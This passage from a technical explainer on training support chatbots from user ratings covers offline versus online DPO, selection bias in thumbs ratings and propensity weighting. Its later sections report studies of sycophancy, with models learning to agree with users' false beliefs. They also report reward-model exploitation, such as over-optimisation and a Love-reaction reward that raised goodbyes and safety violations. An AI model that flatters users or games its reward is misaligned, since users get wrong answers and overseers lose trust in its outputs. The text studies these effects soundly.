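With α = 0.01, a chosen answer starts with a push of 0.38 instead of 0.5 if it is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter. The model therefore learns less from pairs in which the longer answer won. Among models with similar average lengths, this correction improved the win rate by up to 20% on dialogue and by about 15% on summaries. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes another correction, which shortened answers by 10 to 40% while improving performance.

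Neither result means that shorter answers are always better. The support team should check whether its customers preferred the longer answers for a good reason, such as instructions for printing a return label. Controlling length also doesn't stop a model from using other shortcuts. Rafailov and colleagues found that their models still over-optimised when trained with Park's length term.

### How much do fresh answers help?

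*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training with the same loss, IPO. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled four public datasets in place of human raters. The offline policy, which had 770 million parameters, trained directly on those labels. The online policy, of the same size, trained on fresh answers it generated, and a smaller preference model trained on the same labels chose the winners. Online training generally did better at the same distance from the starting model, and its best result was higher on all four datasets.

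Tang and colleagues then tried to close the gap by changing the offline data. They saved all the answers from the online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on the fixed file. The new policy had the same answers and labels as the online one, but on most datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training. An answer seems to be most useful for training while the model is still likely to write it.

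Better answers didn't close the gap between offline and online training either. When both answers in each pair came from the finished online model, which was much better than the starting model, offline training improved the policy only slightly. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting model worked better. Increasing the policy's size, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap slowly.

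The exception was Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between answers from two models. On its data, training on the shuffled file came much closer to matching online training, and the original gap was also smaller than on summaries or helpfulness. Of the four datasets, this one is the most similar to production ratings, so a product team may lose less by working offline than the other results suggest.

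Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a modest gap on a larger model, Tülu 2 13B. They trained it on five preference datasets, using DPO and PPO separately, and tested it on 11 benchmarks. PPO, which used a reward model trained on the same pairs, scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

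The choice of data mattered far more than the training method. Across 14 datasets, average scores after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and the lowest came from Chatbot Arena votes collected up to 2024. Training on an earlier set of Arena votes cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. The PPO model, trained on fresh answers with a reward model, lost less safety, but both tuned models were worse on average than the one they started from. A team with a similar file has reason to check its data before it builds a reinforcement learning system.

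### Why would a reward model help if it learns from the same ratings?

The advantage of online training is puzzling because neither the reward model nor the fresh answers add any human judgement. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that training on fresh answers and training on a fixed log give the same result under ideal conditions, with a reward model and a policy that can express the same preferences.

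They then tested the theory on Reddit summaries with Pythia models, using DPO for both offline and online training. For the online version, they had the model write 25 summaries of each post, then used a reward model trained on the original comparisons to select the best and worst as a new pair. Online DPO performed better than offline DPO with the same number of training steps. It also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO, so the offline run had not used all the information in the ratings.

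Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation for the advantage of online training is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the ratings, and the policy then has to search only among ways of writing that satisfy it. Offline DPO has to learn how to write directly from the comparisons, which is harder. Their evidence is that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked good summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. They doubt that the quantity of fresh answers explains the advantage, because nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely improved the win rate. Drift cannot be the whole explanation either, because both versions used the same penalty.

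If they are right, the benefit should depend on the task. Writing "14 days, with the receipt" is barely harder than checking it against the returns policy, so the support team would gain little on such questions. A reward model would help more with a long explanation of a disputed charge, because a clear explanation is easier to recognise than to write. So far the direct evidence comes from summaries by small models.

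*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows why repeated rounds of DPO on fresh answers can beat training on one large fixed log. Each round moves the model closer to the target, so its next answers give more informative comparisons. Leaving out constants, an offline learner may need C/ε² comparisons to reach an error of ε, where C grows as coverage gets worse, while repeated on-policy rounds need C × log(1/ε). For an error of 0.1, these come to 100C and 2.3C. The proof assumes a simplified model and raters who follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, but experiments on language models also favoured the on-policy version.

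*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, found that offline DPO did better than online DPO when one fixed reward model did all the labelling. Offline DPO rose about 0.6 above its baseline within 200 steps and stayed there, while online DPO never moved more than 0.2 from the baseline. The paper attributes this to online training repeatedly finding answers that the reward model overrates. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) also warns that online rounds may disappoint unless the team keeps updating the reward model as the policy changes.

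Kim and colleagues' theory assumes that every batch gets new, accurate judgements, but the runs in *CroCo* reused an old judge. A team that deploys a tuned model and collects its users' ratings gets new human judgements, and in this respect its slow cycle is better than online training against a frozen reward model.

### The case for short rounds on a fixed file

For a small team, a gap of 0.7 points may not justify PPO's extra cost and engineering. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a fixed-file method meant to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning even for AI agents that carry out research tasks. The model first attempted each task several times, and its developers then paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs for DPO.

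Those pairs were on-policy at the start because the model being trained had written them. A fresh export is also on-policy at first if the team tunes the currently deployed model. The data becomes off-policy only as training changes the model, so a short run with a β that keeps the model close to its starting point loses less than a long one. After deploying the result, the team can collect new ratings and train again.

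Such rounds don't have to follow the model closely. Tang and colleagues found that performance stayed the same when they shuffled the online data slightly and fell only with heavier shuffling. They concluded that an offline method with regularly updated data is in effect an online one.

But very small rounds can do more harm than slightly old data. Kim and colleagues' guarantee holds only if each batch is large enough to move the model in the right direction. Training weekly would give the support team about 350 ratings per round, including 100 thumbs up, so a few careless customers could decide what the model learns. A monthly round is safer at this volume. The team should compare each new version with the original model as well as the previous one, since small changes add up.

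### Logs from an older model, another vendor or an old system prompt

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls data from an older checkpoint or another model family the main limitation of standard DPO. A team can gauge the mismatch by comparing the average log-probability per token that its current model gives to the logged answers with the average for answers the model writes itself. If the averages are −1.5 and −0.4, the totals for a 20-token answer are −30 and −8, so the model is more than a billion times less likely to produce the logged answer than its own. Training on such pairs may hardly change the answers customers read.

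**An older model.** If the two figures are close, the team can use the old ratings much like new ones. If they are far apart, the prompts may be more useful than the answers. The current model can answer the same questions again, and someone can rate the new answers or check them against the returns policy. A reward model trained on the old ratings could rate them faster, but it would be least reliable where the new answers differ most from the old. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the preference model's accuracy fell as the model being trained moved away from the original data.

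In Kim and colleagues' theory, the usefulness of a log from another vendor's model depends on how well its answers cover the target, regardless of their quality. Pairs with one answer from each model carry an extra risk. If the vendor's answer wins 70% of the time and always opens with a friendly greeting, the greeting is also on the winning side in 70% of pairs. DPO may then learn the greeting instead of whatever made the answers better. Supervised fine-tuning on vendor answers that someone has checked is safer because it directly raises the probability of those answers.

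**A changed system prompt.** Coverage applies to each prompt separately, and the system prompt is part of the prompt. Suppose the shop used to tell its assistant to explain every step and now asks for answers of at most two sentences. Even if the model is the same, it would rarely write the log's long answers under the new instruction. Training with the old system prompt keeps the record accurate, but the team can't be sure how much will carry over to the new one. Putting the new system prompt into old records is worse, because a thumbs up on a six-sentence answer would train the model to ignore the two-sentence limit. The team can keep old answers that also satisfy the new instruction, and should collect new ratings for the rest.

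## Who leaves ratings, and how far does that distort the data?

Customers rated 1,400 of the support team's 100,000 chats, and 28.6% of those ratings were thumbs up. Most of the assistant's answers may still be good. Suppose 80% are good, and customers give a thumbs up to 0.5% of the good answers, a thumbs down to 5% of the bad ones, and no other ratings. The 80,000 good answers then get 400 thumbs up and the 20,000 bad ones get 1,000 thumbs down, which match the counts in the team's file.

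The difference between 28.6% and 80% is due to selection bias, which arises because rated chats differ systematically from unrated ones. *Be Causal* (2021), a paper on recommender systems (software that suggests films, songs or products), calls ratings "missing at random" if the chance that a rating is missing doesn't depend on its value. In the example, 99.5% of the potential thumbs up are missing but only 95% of the potential thumbs down, so the ratings are "missing not at random".

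More ratings of the same kind don't help. If bigger buttons doubled both rates, the team would have 2,800 ratings, and 28.6% of them would still be positive. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) defines the bias as the average for all users minus the average for those who respond. With a response rate r, this works out as

bias = (1 − r) × (average of silent users − average of respondents)

For the support team, this is 0.986 × (80.7% − 28.6%), or 51.4 points. When few people respond, the result includes nearly the whole difference between silent and responding users. In the framework's case study, about 0.6% of users responded.

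### The same counts fit a good assistant and a bad one

The team can't infer its assistant's quality from its ratings, because it doesn't know how often customers rate good and bad answers. Each row of this table results in the same 400 thumbs up and 1,000 thumbs down from 100,000 chats.

| Good answers | Good answers rated | Bad answers rated | Ratio k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.50% | 5.00% | 10 |
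| 50% | 0.80% | 2.00% | 2.5 |
| 40% | 1.00% | 1.67% | 1.67 |
| 28.6% | 1.40% | 1.40% | 1 |
| 16.7% | 2.40% | 1.20% | 0.5 |

Here k is how many times as often customers rate a bad answer as a good one. If q is the true share of good answers, then

q / (1 − q) = k × (thumbs up / thumbs down)

Knowing either k or q is enough to calculate the other, but the log contains neither. Without an assumption about k, the ratings show only that between 0.4% and 99% of the answers are good.

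### Do unhappy users rate more often?

Complaints are often easier to find than praise, but that doesn't establish that k is well above 1. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counted 13,582 ChatGPT conversations with signs of dissatisfaction and 5,447 with signs of satisfaction, whereas two large companies found the opposite pattern in surveys.

Park, Cha and Rhim (2018), in *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings*, studied about 170,000 support chats between Samsung customers and human agents. Customers could rate the chat from one to five stars in a survey at the end, and 16.2% did. Of these, 79.7% gave three stars or more. The researchers then trained a neural network on the rated chats and used it to predict ratings for the unrated ones. Only 45.5% of the predicted ratings were three stars or more. Park and colleagues suggest that very dissatisfied customers may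 leave without answering. However, the 45.5% is only a prediction, and the real gap is smaller if customers who didn't answer were happier than those who answered after similar chats.

Google found a similar pattern in a large recommender system. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) reports that the company showed satisfaction surveys uniformly to all users and about 2% responded. The response rate rose with the satisfaction score.

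How customers are asked may explain the difference. An angry customer can press thumbs down in the middle of a chat, but she never sees a survey that appears after she has left. A satisfied customer has little reason to look for a button, but may answer a direct question out of politeness. This is a guess, which a team can test by running both the button and the survey on its own product. Until then, it can't safely assume that its ratings are too pessimistic.

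### Weighting each rating by how rare it is

If the team knew the probability p that each answer gets a rating (its response propensity), it could correct the bias by counting each rating 1/p times. In the first row of the table, each thumbs up stands for 200 chats and each thumbs down for 20. That gives 400 × 200 = 80,000 good answers and 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 bad ones, so an estimated 80% of answers are good.

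This is inverse-propensity weighting. Survey statisticians had long used it when Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied it to recommender systems, where people mostly rate films and songs they chose themselves. In one experiment, the researchers used a computer to fill in every user's rating of every film, then revealed only 5% of the ratings, mostly high ones. They compared two flawed sets of predictions. One gave five stars to some one-star films, and the other gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. On the visible ratings, the first set looked much better, with an average error of 0.011 stars against 0.173. Its true error was four times as large as the other's (0.102 against 0.026), so selection bias can lead a team to choose the worse of two models. The weighted estimates matched the true errors.

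Post-stratification is a simpler correction. The team sorts its chats into groups, measures each group separately and weights the results by each group's share of all chats. Suppose the support team's chats split as follows.

| Topic | Chats | Ratings | Thumbs up | Share liked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 80,000 | 400 | 300 | 75% |
| Refunds | 20,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

Refunds make up a fifth of the chats but 71% of the ratings. Weighting each topic's average by its share of chats gives 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 10% = 62%, more than twice the plain average. Inverse-propensity weighting by topic gives the same answer, because it counts each delivery rating as 200 chats and each refund rating as 20.

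The 62% figure is correct only if satisfied and dissatisfied customers with the same kind of question are equally likely to rate. If dissatisfied customers are five times as likely to rate within each topic, the true share of satisfied customers is 82%, but the table would be identical. Dividing customers into finer groups helps only if it separates the satisfied from the dissatisfied.

The same limit applies to propensities estimated from what a company knows about its users. *Why We Read Wikipedia* (2017) used propensity weights for its reader survey, rather than weighting by group, because it had many characteristics to account for. The weights changed the results only slightly. That could mean that there was little bias, or that the recorded characteristics were only weakly related to its cause.

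When quality itself drives rating, the propensity depends on the rating, which is missing for almost every chat. Schnabel and colleagues handle this case with Bayes' rule:

P(rated | good) = P(good | rated) × P(rated) / P(good)

The first two numbers on the right, 28.6% and 1.4%, come from the log. The third is the share of all answers that are good, which is what the team wants to know. It has to come from a sample in which people don't choose which answers to rate.

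A small random sample of ratings can make a much larger biased log more useful. Yahoo had both kinds of data for music. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) describes how 5,400 users each rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. Yahoo also had the ratings these users had chosen to give. Schnabel and colleagues used 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate the propensities, then trained a recommender on more than 300,000 self-selected ratings. Propensity weighting reduced its mean squared error on the remaining random ratings from 1.89 to 0.99.

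Wrong propensities leave the estimate biased, according to *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020). If the support team assumed customers rate 2.5% of bad answers when the true rate is 5%, each thumbs down would count 40 times instead of 20, and the estimate would fall from 80% to 67%.

Very small propensities also make the estimate less precise. A rating with a propensity of 1 in 10,000 counts as 10,000 chats, a tenth of the month's total, so one customer's mood can shift the whole estimate. Even with the mild weights of 200 and 20, the team's 1,400 ratings give an estimate only as precise as about 610 equally weighted ones would. Google limited its weights to the range between the inverses of the 25th and 75th percentiles of predicted response rates, accepting some remaining bias.

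Google's network predicted both how satisfied a user was and whether the user would respond, and it used the second prediction to weight the training of the first. In a live test, ranking recommendations with the weighted model reduced unsatisfying experiences overall, most among groups that rarely responded, though they rose slightly in the group that responded most. *USM* (2024) describes a similar system for a video service, with a separate response predictor for each type of survey. These systems train a predictor of satisfaction, much like a reward model, so their results concern the ratings and give little evidence of how well weighting would work in DPO or KTO.

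### Can knowledge of rating habits replace a random sample?

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, by Andrea Morandi and Mahesh Viswanathan of Cisco, applies these ideas to language models. It cites a deployed system whose ratings implied 34% quality, while its "recovered" true quality was 83%. If only quality affected who rated, users would have to rate bad answers about 9.5 times as often as good ones to create that gap. The figures come from an earlier disclosure by Gupta and Morandi, *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (2025). The word "recovered" suggests that the 83% came from a correction, so it is weak evidence that the correction works.

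The method first groups chats into topics by the meaning of their text. A statistical model then estimates the share of good answers in each topic, using information from other topics where ratings are few. Finally, post-stratification weights each topic's estimate by the topic's share of all chats.

The basic version assumes that, within a topic, an answer's quality doesn't affect whether users rate it. Without that assumption, each topic has three unknowns (the share of good answers and the rating rates for good and bad ones) but only two useful counts, thumbs up and thumbs down. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore use outside knowledge about rating habits. They assume that users rate about 7% of good answers and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate a bad one, and they allow a generous margin around both numbers.

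The method was tested on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with scores from GPT-4. The 62.5% of answers that scored at least 7 out of 10 counted as good. A program then simulated users, giving each of 18 topics its own rating rate and making bad answers up to ten times as likely as good ones to get a rating.

| Method | Estimated share of good answers | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of ratings | 26% | 36 |
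| Propensity weighting by topic | 38% | 25 |
| Four models without outside knowledge | 30% to 85% | 22 to 33 |
| Model with outside knowledge | 55% | 8 |

As the largest possible ratio varied from 1 to 30, the error of the model with outside knowledge stayed between 4 and 13 points. Its 95% intervals contained the true value in all 50 repetitions of the main test, but they were typically about 40 points wide. Intervals that wide can show that the plain average is misleading, but not whether this month's model is better than last month's.

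The simulated users also fit the assumptions. The typical simulated ratio was about 3.2, close to the assumed 2.5, and users rated 16.7% of answers, about twelve times the support team's rate. When answer quality had no effect on whether simulated users left a rating, the model with outside knowledge was off by 12.5 points, compared with 0.2 for simple weighting by topic. If real users behave like Samsung's, assuming that bad answers attract more ratings would push the estimate in the wrong direction.

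Morandi and Viswanathan suggest taking the assumptions from a dashboard, by setting k to the number of thumbs down per thumbs up, which is 2.5 for the support team. This is correct if half of all answers are good. But with k set this way, the formula gives 50% good answers whatever the counts are. For the support team, the odds are 2.5 × 0.4 = 1. Morandi and Viswanathan deny that their calibration is circular, on the grounds that the wide margins allow for a wrong guess. The margins do keep the model from being overconfident, but the team can't learn from them that the right figure is 80%, as it could from a random sample.

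### Users, topics and moments

Selection bias affects training as well as measurement, and its effect on training depends on whether the log over-represents certain users, topics or moments.

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had given feedback. Of the respondents, 63% were men and 78% were under 35. These figures are weak evidence of who rates, because the survey recruited through social media, online forums and a paid panel, and ChatGPT's early users were mostly men. Comparisons within the sample are more useful. Demographic groups used the types of feedback in similar proportions, except that written comments varied by region. Daily users were more likely than others to give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak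 (0.17 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1).

Heavy users also have more chances to rate. Suppose 10% of the shop's customers are resellers who prefer very short answers, and they leave ten times as many ratings per person as everyone else. They would supply 53% of the ratings. A dashboard would mostly reflect their satisfaction, and training would move the model towards short answers for everyone. Collecting more ratings from the same mix of people would only make the model learn the resellers' preference more reliably.

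Refund chats make up a fifth of the chats but 71% of the ratings, which badly distorts the plain average. In theory, this distorts training much less. For each question, filtered SFT moves the model towards its old distribution of answers, reweighted by the chance that customers rate and like each one. If customers rate refund chats ten times as often whatever the answer, every possible answer to a refund question gets the same factor of ten, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

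In practice, one model answers all the questions, so an over-represented topic can affect its answers on the others. Filtered SFT would be mostly unaffected here, because refunds supply only 100 of the 400 liked answers, close to their share of the chats. KTO would train on all 1,400 ratings, 71% of which concern refunds, and most of those are dislikes. The model might learn to avoid the tone of its refund answers and then avoid it in delivery answers too, which have too few ratings to correct this. A team can limit the effect by bringing each topic's share of the training examples closer to its share of the chats.

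A tendency to rate bad answers more often can also cancel out. If customers rate 0.5% of good answers regardless of wording, the file of liked answers contains the same mix as if everyone had rated. If they also rate 5% of bad answers, again regardless of wording, an answer style that is good 90% of the time gets 47% thumbs up, and one that is good 70% of the time gets 19%. Both figures are far too low, but the better style still ranks higher. The ratings can therefore be usable for training even when a dashboard understates the share of good answers by 51 points, as it does for the second style.

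The ordering becomes unreliable when something other than quality makes customers more likely to rate one answer than another. For example, the chatty answers that end with "Did that help?" prompt customers to rate them. Weighting by topic can't fix this, because both styles are used to answer the same questions.

A log of instant ratings over-represents first impressions, so the team overestimates quality and trains the model on answers that later failed. A customer who reads "Yes, within 30 days" may give a thumbs up at once and learn at the till three weeks later that the answer was wrong. She is unlikely to find the old chat and change her rating. In the 2023 version of ChatGPT that Cooper and Zafiroglu studied, users couldn't change their feedback after submitting it. The team can reduce the error by joining ratings to later outcomes, such as a rejected return or a second complaint about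 the same order.

The thumbs up that users give while saying goodbye also distort the data, because users may be rating earlier answers. An average over whole chats might still be useful, since users who get good help often do end the chat happily. But training on the rated message alone would reward the model's goodbye rather than the earlier answers.

### What a comparison by one user cancels

When a customer chooses between two answers to her own question, her willingness to rate affects both equally. A customer who only ever pressed thumbs down would give nothing but negative ratings to single answers, even if one style satisfied her 90% of the time and another 60%. In side-by-side votes she has to pick a winner, and the first style would usually win.

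If a customer votes on a pair of answers with probability p, her expected contribution to the DPO loss is p times the loss on her preferred answer. A high p gives her more influence but doesn't change which answer she prefers. With single ratings, the probability that she rates an answer she likes differs from the probability that she rates one she dislikes, so her habits affect the balance of likes and dislikes in the data. Pairs built from two customers' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings also depend on these habits.

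Asking users to compare two answers doesn't cancel differences in taste. If resellers prefer short answers and cast half the votes, short answers will still win too often. It also doesn't correct for topics that rarely get votes, but the team can choose when to show two answers, which gives it some control over the topics that it lacks when users decide which answers to rate. Skipped votes can also distort the data. If most people skip when the answers are long, most votes will be on short answers or from patient readers.

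### Collecting ratings that need less correction

Reviewing unrated chats is the quickest way to find out how biased the ratings are. The support team could draw 300 chats at random, whether or not customers rated them, and have someone check the answers against the returns policy. If 240 are good, the estimate is 80%, give or take 4.5 points. The formula then gives a k between about 8 and 14, which is precise enough to set rough propensities for the rest of the log. Sampling 150 chats from each topic instead would show more clearly how the assistant handles refunds, and the team could then weight the two results by each topic's share of chats.

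Reviewers and customers may disagree about what counts as good, so the reviewer should also judge some rated chats without seeing the thumbs. If she approves of a third of the disliked answers, many customers were probably rejecting the policy, and the team shouldn't use her judgements in place of missing thumbs. The reviewed answers can also go into the training file to represent customers who never press a button.

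**Asking a random sample of users** gives ratings that come from customers themselves. *When a Voice Assistant Asks for Feedback* (Deng and Murari, 2021) tested how people react to being asked. Amazon randomly assigned 50,000 users of a voice assistant to two groups. In one group, the assistant asked for feedback after fewer than 1% of interactions, with questions such as "did that answer your question?" Over eight weeks, the groups showed no significant difference in conversations, active days or return visits. The test involved voice commands and rare questions, so it doesn't show that users would accept a pop-up after every chat.

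How often to ask depends on how active the user is. In Deng and Murari's data, response rates rose up to three questions a week for the least active customers and up to four for moderately active ones. The most active customers showed no such limit up to five. Without a cap on requests, occasional users tend to stop answering.

Asking users at random controls who sees the question but not who answers it, as Google's 2% response rate shows. Suppose the support team asks 2,000 random customers, and 45% of the satisfied and 30% of the dissatisfied ones answer. The ratings will be 86% positive when only 80% of customers are satisfied. This 6-point error is far smaller than the 51-point error from the buttons, largely because so many people answered. The team should also record every unanswered request so that it can calculate the response rate and compare it between topics. *User Sentiment as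 a Success Metric* (2019) notes that optional surveys suffer from non-response bias even when a company assigns two versions of a product at random, because the version can affect who responds.

**Caps on ratings per user** limit the influence of the few people who rate most often. Suppose 20 users leave 30 ratings each and 800 others leave one each. The 20 make up 2% of the raters but supply 43% of the 1,400 ratings. If the team keeps at most three ratings per user, chosen at random, 860 remain and the 20 supply 7% of them. The team could also keep every rating but give those from frequent raters less weight, so that no user's ratings count for more than three in total.

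Without a per-customer cap, the average estimates satisfaction per chat (if the other biases are absent), and a customer with 30 chats rightly counts more. A cap moves the estimate towards satisfaction per customer. A cap is usually safer for training, because one person's habits can otherwise dominate a small file. Deng and Murari excluded the most active 0.2% of customers because some might be developers' test accounts, which are worth looking for in any log.

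**Reweighting the training file** should come last, after a random sample has shown which groups rate too much or too little. The team can multiply each record's loss by its weight or, if the software doesn't support that, draw records in proportion to their weights. It should limit the largest weights and compare the result with an unweighted run, because a large weight also makes careless ratings in its group count more. Reweighting can't help with a topic that nobody rates. If customers never rate answers about gift cards, for example, the team has to ask them or read those chats itself.

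## What does a model learn when user approval stands in for quality?

Even if every customer rated every answer, the support team's file would still record approval, and customers sometimes approve of wrong answers. A customer who wants to return a sale item after three weeks will like the wrong answer, "Yes, within 30 days", better than the right one, which is that she had only 14 days. Her thumbs up is honest, but training on it makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

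Customers like a fraction a of correct answers and a fraction b of wrong ones. If everyone rates and filtered SFT reaches its optimum, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a/b. The table starts with a model that is right 80% of the time.

| Kind of error | a | b | Correct after one round | Correct after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 80% | 20% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
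| Hidden | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Welcome | 70% | 90% | 76% | 24% |

Several things commonly raise b. People like to hear that they are right. They can't see an error in a database they have no access to, which is why simulated customers in an earlier experiment thanked an agent that had failed them. Most people rate an answer before acting on it, and many press thumbs up to say goodbye. Using thumbs up as a goodbye also raises a, which brings the ratio closer to one and makes the ratings less informative.

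### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

The best-known early evidence on sycophancy comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dialogue data. Crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature mattered to the crowdworkers' choices. The statistical model correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

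Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which answer crowdworkers preferred, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Other things being equal, the crowdworkers also preferred truthful answers.

The difference between approval and quality matters more when the truth is hard to recognise. In a second test, crowdworkers without internet access compared two answers to a person who held one of 266 common misconceptions. One answer agreed convincingly, and the other corrected the mistake and explained why. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2, trained partly on human judgements, did worse. It scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time and, for the hardest misconceptions, above an explained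 correction 45% of the time.

These crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves. Customers who rate replies to their own mistaken beliefs have more reason to like agreement, so the problem may be worse in production ratings than in the experiment.

Agreeing with the user is often correct, so counting all agreement as sycophancy would exaggerate the harm. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used an AI grader to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. The grader agreed with the majority of three human judges on 92% of a test set. The table gives, in percentage points, the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

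| Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers playing the user (Anthropic's dialogue data) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Across all claims, the preference for agreeable answers is weak. In about half of the Chatbot Arena comparisons the two answers were equally agreeable, and when they differed, visitors picked the more agreeable one 59% of the time. But of the three groups, Chatbot Arena visitors most clearly rewarded agreement with invalid moral claims. They are also the closest to a product's users, because they vote on answers to their own questions. The gap in their votes grew from 7.8 points when little was at stake for the user to 16.3 when a lot was. The three groups saw different questions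 and answers, so the contrast between them may not come only from who was choosing.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model can learn the wrong behavior even from answers that deserved approval. Suppose 100 customers state a return period and ask the assistant to confirm it. Ninety are right, ten are wrong, and all of them like an answer that agrees. Someone can check the file against the returns policy and remove the ten wrong answers, but the other ninety still open with some form of "Yes, that's right". A model trained on them may learn to confirm whatever period the customer states. The team has to add examples in which the assistant politely corrects a customer, because the approved answers will include few of them.

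### How a small preference becomes a habit

A slight lean in the ratings can produce a large change in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Take a customer who states a false belief, and let p be the probability that the reference model agrees with it. At the optimum of full RLHF, that probability changes by

p × (1 − p) × (M_a − M_c) / Z

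where M_a is the average of exp(r/β) over answers that agree, M_c is the same average over answers that correct her, and Z = p × M_a + (1 − p) × M_c. Sycophancy grows if M_a is larger than M_c.

The table shows how often the tuned model agrees with the customer in three invented cases. In the first and third, every agreeing answer scores 0.5 above every correction. In the second, every correction scores 1 and nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, but the remaining one in ten flatter the customer so well that they score 3.

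| | Before | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement scores a little higher | 20% | 24% | 29% | 40% |
| A few agreeing answers score very high | 20% | 17% | 21% | 58% |
| The model almost never agrees at first | 0.1% | 0.13% | 0.16% | 0.27% |

In the second row, agreeing answers average only 0.3, so the reward favours corrections, and light training makes the model more honest. Worryingly, stronger training reverses this effect by favouring the rare flattering answers. Shapira and colleagues proved that comparing average scores is enough to predict the direction of change only when optimisation is weak.

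When the reference model firmly rejects the false belief, training has little agreement to amplify, as the third row shows. But at β = 0.1, the same model would agree with the belief 13% of the time.

The proof concerns full RLHF, but DPO has the same optimum under ideal conditions, so leaving out the reward model doesn't remove the effect. In the paper's experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration.

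The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user, just large enough to stop agreement with false beliefs from rising above its starting level. This requires a way to recognise false beliefs. A belief about a return period can be checked against the shop's policy, but there is no such document for checking whether a user was right to stop speaking to his brother.

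### Some of the sycophancy is there before preference training

Ratings may get too much of the blame for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models (OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B) after each stage of training. Three benchmarks measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often it echoed the user's opinions, and how far it protected the user's self-image when giving advice.

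After supervised fine-tuning, each model's sycophancy score on each benchmark was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four, and left it unchanged in one. Tülu 3, for instance, echoed opinions more often after preference training (92.0%, up from 84.8%) but gave in to objections less often (45.1%, down from 50.9%).

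This fits the theory better than it seems to, since Shapira and colleagues' formula allows preference training to either increase or reduce sycophancy. Older evidence on the training stage at which sycophancy starts also conflicts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one team that found it in models with only pretraining, and a later attempt that failed to repeat the result on OpenAI's base models.

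Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each training dataset activated a model's internal representation of sycophancy. In all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets came from the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage. For a team with exported ratings, filtered SFT is therefore not a safe alternative to preference training, because it teaches the model to copy the answers that customers liked, including flattering ones. However, none of the three models had learned from its own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the study doesn't show how much sycophancy production ratings would add.

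### What happened when Meta trained for hearts

The clearest measurements on real users come from Han and colleagues, who used Love reactions to train the Meta AI assistant. They trained a Love classifier on a million messages, then used its score alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety in full RLHF on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Meta tested three versions that differed only in the weight of the Love reward, each on at least a million prompts from live users.

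| | No Love reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

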